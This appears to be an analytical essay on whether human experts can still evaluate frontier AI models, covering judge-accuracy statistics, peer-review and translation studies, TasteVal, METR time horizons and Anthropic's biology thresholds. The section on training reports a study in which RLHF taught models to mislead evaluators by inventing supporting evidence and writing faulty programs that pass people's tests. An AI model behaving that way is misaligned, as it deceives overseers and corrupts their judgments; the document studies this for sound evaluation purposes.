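Other work doesn't settle whether a reviewer must outperform a model to judge it. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, cite those experiments and report similar disagreement among scientists who rated criticisms of research papers. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. If experts disagree this much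 about what matters, it isn't clear what it would mean for a reviewer to judge accurately.

### A judge who is sometimes wrong

Where one output really is better, the effect of an unreliable judge is easy to calculate. Suppose a tester shows the judge pairs of outputs, one from a new model and one from an old model. The new model's output is truly better with probability w, and the judge is right with probability q. The judge picks the new model either by being right when it is better or by being wrong when it is worse, so its observed win rate is

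P = wq + (1 − w)(1 − q) = 1/2 + (2q − 1)(w − 1/2)

The measured advantage of the new model is its true advantage multiplied by 2q − 1. If w is 0.6, a judge with q = 0.9 reports a win rate of 58% and a judge with q = 0.6 reports 52%.

A smaller advantage takes more comparisons to detect. At the usual standards, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed is about

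n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [4(P − 1/2)²]

| Judging accuracy q | Observed win rate when w = 0.6 | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 58% | 306 |
| 0.75 | 55% | 784 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 50% | no number is enough |

Reviewers who fall behind a model may at first still be able to judge it, but only with many more comparisons. At half an hour each, 4,900 comparisons take 2,450 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one expert. A big enough improvement takes far fewer comparisons to detect. If the new model is better 90% of the time, even the judge with q = 0.6 prefers it in 58% of comparisons and needs only about 306 of them.

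A poor judge pulls every win rate toward 50%. If a model wins about half its comparisons with a human expert, the two may be equally good, or the judge may be unable to tell which is better.

The formula also assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever output is better. Often that's false. Let q₁ be the judge's accuracy when the new model is better and q₀ the accuracy when the old one is:

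P = wq₁ + (1 − w)(1 − q₀)

If the two models are equally good (w = 0.5) but the judge prefers the new model's style, with q₁ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.6, the new model wins 60% of the time. More comparisons would make the tester more confident that the new model is better, even though it isn't.

A tester who knows both accuracies can work backwards to w. Kim and colleagues made this kind of correction when they used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two criticisms of a paper made the same point. On 164 pairs that people had labelled by hand, GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of the real matches and correctly rejected 96.8% of the other pairs. If only 3% of all pairs match, a model with these accuracies will report matches in nearly 6%, and more than half of those will be false. The correction removes this overestimate as long as the hand-labelled pairs resemble the rest. For a model that has overtaken its reviewers,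 the cases with known answers are probably the easier ones, so the accuracies measured on them may be too high.

### Why more judges may not help

If judges make their mistakes independently, a majority vote can be much more accurate than a single judge. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time are right 65% of the time as a panel, and 101 of them are right about 98% of the time. A majority vote can't correct mistakes that all the judges share. If every doctor on a panel learned the same wrong fact in medical school, they will outvote a model that has it right, however many doctors there are. If all judges make the same mistake on 30% of comparisons and each is right 86% of the time on the rest, each judge is still right about 60% of the time, but no panel of any size can be right more than 70% of the time.

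Bui and Mai found a severe case in the Singapore reports. They compared two options, keeping the final figure quoted in each report or replacing it with the latest result from the model's notebook. The two figures agreed in 43 of the 48 reports, but both were wrong in 35 of those, so anyone who treated agreement as confirmation would have approved 35 wrong figures. Both were also wrong in the five reports where they differed.

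AI reviewers seem especially likely to raise the same points as each other. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a criticism from one AI reviewer matched a criticism from another in about 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this difference arises because the AI reviews were half as long. Two identical lists of four points match in 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine match in only 9 of 81, or 11%. But length explains only about a twofold difference, and the observed difference is sevenfold. The figures suggest that three AI reviewers provide fewer than three independent opinions, but they don't show how much accuracy a panel of AI reviewers loses, because they count shared points rather than shared mistakes.

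### Translators and the first claims of parity

The most thorough dispute over who is fit to judge a model began in March 2018, when Microsoft researchers claimed that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), bilingual crowd workers scored translations one sentence at a time. Their scores did not differ significantly between the system and professional translators.

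Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed professional translators two translations of material from the same test and asked which conveyed the source better. On single sentences, the translators preferred the machine translation 50% of the time and the human one 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On whole documents, they preferred the human translation, 52% to 37%. A sentence can be fine by itself and still clash with the one before it, for instance by giving the same person a different name. For fluency, the translators preferred the human translations in both formats, by a wider margin on documents.

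Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another flaw. Some of the Chinese test articles had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. When they kept only articles originally written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher than the machine translations. Among the evaluators, professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and distinguished human from machine translations more clearly.

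This is the best historical support for the second premise. Experts who could still translate better than the system saw a difference that less skilled judges had missed, and the claim of parity was premature, as expected when weak judges pull the result toward 50%. But the professionals also missed the human lead in accuracy when they saw only single sentences, and their expertise helped once they had enough text.

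Nobody could grade the translators' judgments, because translation has no answer key. Toral and colleagues relied on how much the professionals agreed with each other and how well they separated the two kinds of translation. Neither measure proves that they preferred the better translation. The internists who compared diagnostic write-ups by a physician and an AI probably noticed a difference too, but misread it. The document result is more convincing because it has a simple explanation. Documents can contain errors that single sentences can't.

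### Doctors who could no longer improve the answers

By 2025, physicians could no longer improve a model's output on at least one test. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations. 262 physicians wrote criteria for good replies, such as advising emergency care when the symptoms call for it, and GPT-4.1 checked which criteria each reply met.

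OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies themselves. Those who started from replies by September 2024 models improved on them, but those who started from replies by April 2025 models did not, on average. Physicians who worked without AI replies scored far below both groups.

Criteria written by physicians still separated the models easily, with GPT-4o scoring 32% and o3 scoring 60%, even though physicians might have struggled to improve those models' replies. Improving a reply requires noticing what is wrong with it, so that difficulty seems to fit the premise that reviewers become less able to judge models as their lead shrinks. But physicians could say in advance what a good reply should contain, which was enough to measure progress between the models.

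GPT-4.1 graded the physicians' replies, and Arora and colleagues found that it agreed with physicians' own marks about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The task is a bigger weakness, because doctors don't normally write long chatbot replies. An edit that made a reply shorter and easier to read could also have lost points for leaving something out. Some of the measured failure to improve replies may reflect a difference of opinion about how much to tell a patient.

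### Training that makes mistakes harder to see

A reviewer can also become less accurate without the model improving at the task. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that they rate highly. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, training rewards both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was right, and their decisions were compared with the known answers. After RLHF training, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and by 18.3% on the programming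 task. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence on the reading task, and to write faulty programs that still passed the tests people ran on the programming task.

The study checked the evaluators' judgments against ground truth, so its result is firmer than those from translation and medicine. The evaluators had little time, and with a day per program they would surely have caught more errors. Even so, the study is a problem for anyone who wants to infer reviewers' accuracy from the capability gap. The model's ability at the tasks, and therefore the gap between it and its evaluators, had barely changed, but the evaluators had become much worse at judging it. In the terms of the formula, training had raised q₁ and lowered q₀, and a tester who counted approvals would have recorded an improvement.

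### Who reviews the reviewers?

Criticisms of scientific papers are hard to judge because papers are long and the value of a criticism is partly a matter of taste. Kim and colleagues studied 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for which the publisher had released the human reviews. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to figures, supplementary files and code. Then 45 scientists with matching expertise spent 469 hours rating whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

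GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer the scientists chose as best for each paper. The best human reviewers were correct more often (92.3% against 86.2%), but GPT-5.2 scored higher overall, mainly because the scientists considered its points more significant.

Significance is also the rating the scientists agreed on least. Random disagreement would normally hide an advantage, but a shared preference could create one. The AI criticisms followed a fixed format of a claim, then quotations and comments, and the scientists knew which reviewers were AI by the time they compared them overall. If a neat list of evidence makes a point seem more significant, it would sway many scientists in the same direction. In the overall comparison, they judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, a less decisive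 result than the item-by-item scores suggest.

To test how well the scientists judged the criticisms, Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate 908 of them. The scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but they marked most criticisms correct and would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted by lopsided ratings and gives 0.82. For ratings of the criticisms' significance, kappa is 0.31 and AC1 is 0.44, so those ratings look unreliable by either measure.

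The scientists could nevertheless check points that they probably would not have found themselves. GPT-5.2 pointed out that one paper's equations didn't clearly match its code. The scientist who rated that criticism was impressed, and admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes so long. Specialists also caught errors in the models' reviews that a general reader would miss. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce the result, but the specialist explained that physicists at CERN keep such details internal and nobody expects them in a paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality study had ignored a known bias, which the authors had in fact corrected in the methods section. These checks depended on knowing the field or reading the right page, not on being able to write a better review than the model.

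The models in that study date from late 2025. In October 2026 a Harvard working paper reported a far larger AI lead. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts. Another company's model, GPT-5.5, compared each human review with the AI review in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 rated it higher both times. The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons and the other two were undecided, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).

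An AI judge that almost always prefers AI writing needs a check. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing which review was which, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. But EconoTimes notes that they hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a review sounded useful but not whether it was right. Erz (2026) adds in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields, and that a language model wrote the dimensions on which the AI judge compared the reviews. He accepts that language models are excellent reviewers and uses them on his own drafts. His point about the dimensions matters less for the overall ranking, which GPT-5.5 made from the two reviews alone. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when GPT-5.5 was later given the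 full manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

The two studies reached different results on whether humans or models make more mistakes. The Harvard audit found that 57 of 1,039 claims in the AI reviews were wrong (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 in the human reviews (15.9%). In the study of *Nature*-family papers, the best human reviewers made fewer mistakes than any of the models. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than those models and may be more accurate. The studies also used different definitions of a mistake. The Harvard audit counted a claim as wrong when the manuscript contained evidence against it. The complaint about the CERN paper would not have counted as wrong under that definition, because the details were missing, and it took a particle physicist to say that this didn't matter.

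King and Worthington did not track whether authors improved their papers after reading the reviews. That would be the closest thing to ground truth for a review, and it takes months to collect. Without that data, the Harvard result is strong evidence that AI reviews are more accurate about what a manuscript contains and more appealing to informed readers, but weaker evidence that they lead to better science.

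### Good solvers and good reviewers

Bui and Mai avoided the problem of taste by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two models, Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly when working alone. Each then read the answers and justifications of a third model, Haiku-5-5, and kept or replaced each answer. Haiku-5-5 had answered 786 correctly, so both reviewers were slightly more accurate than the model they reviewed.

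| Reviewer | Correct alone | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

GPT-5.4-mini improved the draft answers and Haiku-4-5 made them worse, though their solo scores alone would have given a tester no reason to prefer either. Haiku-4-5 would have done better to ignore the draft and submit its own answers. The two were about equally good at fixing mistakes, but Haiku-4-5 more often changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

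Across four such experiments, choosing a procedure by how often its final answers were correct gave 79.7% accuracy on new questions, compared with 76.8% when choosing by solo scores. The choice made no difference on a second task, in which a very small model checked calculations. The experiments involved no people, and a reviewer who replaces answers does more than judge them, so the figures don't apply directly to human experts. But unlike the studies of peer review, these experiments had answer keys to establish who was right, and they show that a reviewer can outperform a model and still judge its work badly.

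The same figures show how a reviewer can become harmful as a model improves. Let a be the share of drafts that are already correct, r the share of wrong answers the reviewer repairs, and s the share of correct answers the reviewer spoils. Review helps only if (1 − a)r is greater than as, that is, if

a < r / (r + s)

Haiku-4-5 repaired 46% of wrong answers and spoiled 16% of correct ones, so at those rates it helps only when fewer than about 75% of drafts are correct. GPT-5.4-mini repaired 43% and spoiled 8%, so its limit is about 84%. These limits are probably too high for both reviewers, because the mistakes that remain in a better model's drafts are likely harder to spot.

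## How long experts stay ahead, and how much time a search for better ones buys

The warning argument's third premise is that suitable experts become scarce before they run out, and that this scarcity gives testers notice. When a model overtakes one expert, testers can look for a better one. How much notice they get depends on how far the next expert is ahead of the model and how fast the model is improving.

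### What a wider search buys

Suppose ability at some task follows a bell curve among the people a tester could recruit, and the tester picks candidates at random. The best of 10 candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation measures how widely ability is spread, and about one person in six is more than one above the mean. Larger searches find better people, but each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before. The last column of the table assumes an invented rate of progress, with a model gaining one standard deviation every six months.

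| Candidates tested | Best candidate, in standard deviations above the mean | Time gained over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.8 months |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.4 months |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.7 months |

Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 10 extends the best expert's lead over the model by about ten months. Expanding the search from 1,000 to 10,000 adds less than four months and, if the test lasts four hours, takes another 36,000 hours of people's time. If the larger search takes more than four months to organise, the model will pass the new champion before the search is over.

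The heights in the table are also correct only if the test measures ability perfectly. On a real test, the top scorer was probably lucky as well as good. If r is the correlation between test scores and true ability, the top scorer's true ability is on average only r times the height in the table. With r = 0.7, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has an average true ability about 2.27 standard deviations above the mean, which is lower than that of the best of 100 on a perfect test.

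Testers know who has won prizes and who wrote the leading papers, so a shortlist of ten can include someone whom a random search would take thousands of attempts to find. Starting with such strong candidates leaves less to gain from searching further. In a narrow field, the search can also run out of candidates. If only 50 people in the world can do the task at all, the best of them is about 2.25 standard deviations above that group's mean, and spending more on the search won't find anyone better.

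### Counting the people tested

The same bell curve shows how many candidates a tester must try before one of them beats the model. If the model stands m standard deviations above the human mean, the number is on average

N = 1 / [1 − Φ(m)]

where Φ(m) is the share of people below m. For a model one standard deviation above the mean, N is about 6. At two it is 44, at three 741, and at four about 31,600. At the invented rate, a year passes between the search that takes 6 candidates and the one that takes 741.

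A company could truthfully announce at both times that it had found an expert who beat its model, and outsiders could not tell from the announcement that such people had become more than a hundred times rarer. To see the change, they would need to know how many people the company had to test, which companies rarely report. In their audit of vision benchmarks, Kang and colleagues found that published baselines often omit even the number of people who took part. The number who tried and lost to the model is even harder to find.

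The count is comparable over time only if the company keeps recruiting experts in the same way. A company that tries a hundred applicants one year and goes straight to a famous specialist the next will report that its search got easier. It would therefore have to publish its selection method along with the count.

### Two searches that ended

Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers, who make software run faster, is a rare case in which outsiders know how many people were in the pool. Applicants had a few hours to speed up a program for a simulated chip, and more than 1,000 people had taken the test by January 2026, when Anthropic explained why it was redesigning it. Claude Opus 4 had outperformed most applicants within the time limit, but the company could still identify the strongest ones. About six months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched those too. Because Anthropic let applicants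 use AI tools, the sensible strategy for nearly all of them would have been to give the task to Claude.

That is much faster than the invented rate. If Opus 4 was already ahead of 95% of applicants, it was about 1.6 standard deviations above their mean, while the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. The models would then have gained 1.6 standard deviations in half a year. At that speed, searching 1,000 candidates instead of 10 would extend the human lead by about six months instead of ten. The calculation is rough, because Anthropic revised the test between the two models and applicants are hardly a random sample. The result also depends on the time limit. Anthropic had run out of applicants who could beat Claude in a few hours, but people with unlimited time still could.

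Epoch AI searched for people who could write problems. In May 2025 it brought about thirty mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend to work on Tier 4, the research-level part of FrontierMath, and try to find questions that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't answer. Problem writers have an advantage over test takers, such as the teams at Epoch AI's MIT competition, because they can build a question around a result they already know in their own specialty and don't need to solve it against the clock.

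When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the corrected version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, so the mathematicians' work had lasted fourteen months.

This case supports the third premise fairly well. An organisation that has to fly in thirty mathematicians to find questions a model can't answer knows that its usual supply is running low, and here it knew sixteen months before the test stopped working. But the warning covered only one kind of test, with short answers that a computer can check. A mathematician who can no longer write a question of that kind that stumps the model may still be better than the model at deciding which theorem is worth proving.

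### TasteVal's 24 experts

Each search yields only a couple of data points, so neither shows how fast models were improving in between. *TasteVal*, which P-Zero Research published in October 2026, tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026 on the same tasks as human experts. The eight AI research tasks include selecting training data, adapting existing models to new purposes and making models resist adversarial prompts. P-Zero Research keeps the details secret so that no model can be trained on them.

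The participant, human or machine, designs experiments and interprets the results but never writes code. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment on a single graphics processor and sends back a report, and the participant then designs the next one. The agent is given no indication of whether the participant is a person or a model. A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time, and its result is the final submission's score on data the participant has never seen.

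The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each had research experience related to the task and was paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before starting. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. With eight tasks, there were only three experts per task on average, and the best of three lies on average just 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With ten experts per task, the baseline would have been about 0.7 standard deviations higher.

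TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much processor time two participants need to reach the same score. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. If the expert finished lower, taking 40 hours to reach that score, and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finished lower, taking 40 hours, and the expert passed that score after 10, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

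The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the tasks, presumably for safety reasons, but excluding that task for everyone barely changes its multiplier. Its runs cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts' runs, so a comparison at equal cost would probably favour it more. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 (0.76 to 3.81) on the seven tasks it didn't refuse, so it may have been behind the experts.

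The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can be many times as large on one as on another. The paper reports the trend with more confidence. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54) before the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) since then.

At that rate, Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 implies that models drew level with the experts about three and a half months before its release. The ends of the multiplier's interval give dates from less than three weeks to more than six months before release. An alarm set at a multiplier of 0.5 would have gone off 14 months before models drew level on the trend up to December 2025, but it goes off only three months before on the trend since, which is too late for anyone who needs nine months to build better safeguards.

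### Why final scores show no such break

TasteVal's second measure, the performance multiplier, gives much less cause for alarm. It ignores processor time and compares only final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak submission scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. It has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8), with no significant break in December 2025.

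Both measures come from the same runs. They can move at different speeds because researchers tend to make quick progress at first and slow progress later. Take an invented expert who reaches a score of 0.25 after two and a half hours, 0.5 after five hours, and 1 only after the full 40. Three successive models end their own 40 hours at those three scores:

| Model's final score | Time at which the expert reached it | Compute multiplier |
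|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 hours | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 5 hours | 0.125 |
| 1 | 40 hours | 1 |

From the first model to the second, the final score and the compute multiplier both double. From the second to the third, the score doubles again but the multiplier grows eightfold, which is three doublings. If final scores double every 14.6 months throughout, the multiplier doubles every 14.6 months between the first and second models and about every 4.9 months between the second and third. This apparent acceleration comes entirely from the expert's curve, which flattens at the higher final scores of the later models.

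The real experts' progress seems to have had this shape, at least early on. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed less than three hours to match what it achieved in 40. But the shape of the curve may not explain everything, because recent models also behave differently late in a run. After the thirtieth hour, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved the test score of their chosen submission, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. The test for a break in the final scores gave p = 0.12, so the test could have missed a smaller acceleration.

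The capability gap, G, compares scores under the same budget, so it is closer to the measure that shows steadier progress. Someone watching G would have seen models approach the experts at an even pace, while someone watching processor time would have seen them pass the experts quickly. Processor time matters more to a company short of processors, since a model that needs half as many hours is worth as much to it as doubling the speed of its existing processors. It also matters to forecasters. When P-Zero Research put the three-month trend into a published forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the median arrival date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The paper calls this a naive extrapolation, and the result assumes that the parts of research TasteVal doesn't measure improve just as quickly.

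### Is efficiency the same as taste?

The choice of problem is the largest part of research taste that the paper leaves unmeasured. It defines taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results, but every participant in its study works on an assigned problem. Many researchers would say that picking the problem is most of what they mean by taste. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark asks models to judge research proposals, but it scores them against experts' preferences, so it depends on the experts having good judgment.

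Defining taste as efficiency raises a different difficulty, because a participant can be efficient without having any new ideas. P-Zero Research used a model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they departed from published methods. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Of the human submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published parts, and 8% changed one of the parts. The tasks evidently reward good combinations of known techniques, and an inventive researcher would have had little chance to show that talent in 40 hours on one processor.

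The transcripts show that people remained better at one thing, checking whether a gain was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a gain. It still roughly matched the experts overall, perhaps because TasteVal's scores contain little noise. Such checks could matter much more in research where one run costs millions and results are harder to interpret.

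P-Zero Research also tested how much the models depend on a clear score by hiding the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted the hidden-score version and would presumably have done worse on it too, so the drop doesn't show that they would have regained the lead.

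### Experts on a common scale

TasteVal covers one kind of work and three experts per task. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place whole groups of people on a general scale of ability, the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had developed it to compare models that never took the same tests. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score as

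score = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(C − D)])

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. Fitting all the scores at once then yields every C and D. The lab added groups of people to the data as if they were further models, using human scores from published papers.

| People or model | Capability C |
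|---|---|
| Top performers | 4.53 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Single domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Average human | 0.55 |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data. By this measure, models passed domain experts in 2025 and came close to matching a committee of them. The lab fitted a straight line to the leading models' results and forecast that they would reach the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

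The forecast implies how much time testers would gain from better reviewers. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the line rises by about 0.8 a year. At that rate, replacing a single domain expert with a committee gains around six months, and replacing the expert with a top performer gains two and a half years. Two and a half years would be very useful to testers, but that number is the weakest in the table.

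Only two scores in the lab's main data come from top performers. The best player scored 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photo was taken, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90% on MATH, a collection of competition problems for school pupils. The medallist's score covers all difficulty levels, but the lab entered it for the hardest level only, which probably overstates how well the medallist would do at that level. Neither score helps much in estimating how long the best virologist or engineer will stay ahead of models.

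The committee's 2.97 is no more reliable. One of its two scores is the 35% that all the teams at the MIT competition achieved together, which models have since far exceeded. The other is 79.6% on a finance benchmark, which measures how often experts agreed with each other rather than whether they were right. There is more data on domain experts, but it is inconsistent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one group of experts scored 81.2% and another 69.7%.

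A single scale also works poorly for people who are good at things that models find hard. The lab removed 8 of 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense, because including them ranked the average human above the domain expert. Average people had taken mainly the common-sense tests, which count as difficult because models used to fail them, while experts had taken mainly science tests. The lab acknowledges this and plans to use several scales. Until it does, the ranking of the human groups depends partly on which tests it kept.

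One reader objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs, so models can't have overtaken them. The lab replied that its result concerns closed-ended technical questions under time limits, on which real experts did score lower than the leading models. I think any tester would say both are right, because the reader's objection applies to the names of the groups and doesn't dispute the scores.

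### Where people were still ahead in November 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, avoids the need for an expert who can beat the model. It asks people only to finish a task, and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. If h is the horizon and t the time a person needs, the chance of success follows the same kind of curve as the capability scale:

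p = 1 / (1 + exp[−b(log h − log t)])

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task when the time the task takes people equals the model's time horizon. The people METR times are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR doesn't need the best expert in a thousand, because a model far better than all thousand can still fail at a task that takes them a month.

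The method runs short of people in a different way, because someone has to spend a month doing a month-long task. At the $119 an hour that TasteVal assumed for its experts, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs about $19,000. By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't measure reliably above 16 hours with its tasks. For some tasks, it had no reliable record of how long people took and used estimates.

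ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. METR may also have used stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that could not be tested with the available data. If a job that takes a typical expert 16 hours took METR's specialist 8, a model that completes it gets credit for only 8. The search for better experts would then make models' progress look slower than it was.

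In November 2026, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the warning that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgment. These tasks bear on how far AI can take over AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined that question inside one company two weeks earlier.

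People kept their lead on the judgment tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the lack of useful designs, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful, but the change suggests that the human lead shrank a good deal in a year.

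The most likely reason for the lead is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody knows for months or years whether the choice was good. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier and simpler to check. Experts in judgment-heavy work may therefore stay ahead longer than engineers and mathematicians did.

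Testers will find it hard to tell how much longer experts will stay ahead of the models. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. In evaluation design, the experts who are still ahead also grade the models' work. Like the grandmasters in Manheim's example, they might give a low mark to a design that exposed a weakness they had never considered.

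## How AI companies use the remaining human advantage in safety decisions

METR staff grade the evaluations that models design, and the models have yet to match these staff. AI companies rely on the same kind of judgment in decisions with much higher stakes. Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards for models that reach certain capability thresholds, including one for models that can replace leading weapons scientists and another for models that can replace Anthropic's own researchers. With each major release, the company publishes a system card that explains whether the model has reached these thresholds. The company's reasoning now depends less on test scores than on what experts and staff think the model still does badly.

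### Two thresholds for biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new weapons.

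CB-1 concerns uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. A model can provide uplift while still trailing every expert. CB-2 concerns the capability gap between the model and the best people in the field. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, as it did with earlier models, although it finds this hard to establish with full confidence. It concludes that the model has not reached CB-2.

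Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, about 36 points above the expert average. Anthropic counts this as evidence about CB-1. Experts lost their lead on that test long ago, and the decision about CB-2 depends on a different lead, which the test doesn't measure.

The test also no longer helps much in comparing recent models. Mythos 5, released in June, scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. On an older implementation of the test, the order was reversed, with Opus 5 at 0.59 and Mythos 5 at 0.56. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

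Anthropic considers automated tests necessary but insufficient, so it also uses the opinions of people who have tried to use the model. The tests cover a limited piece of work in a limited time, so they can miss a general improvement that makes all biological research faster. Their designers also choose tasks that bring out particular abilities, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the model would be useful in a working laboratory.

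### What the experts thought of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence, virology and biosecurity to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate how much it had helped.

| Rating | Value of the model's help |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search |
| 1 | A basic summary of published work, like that of a specialist with one or two years' experience |
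| 2 | Specific information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields |
| 3 | Guidance comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare, crucial insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert |

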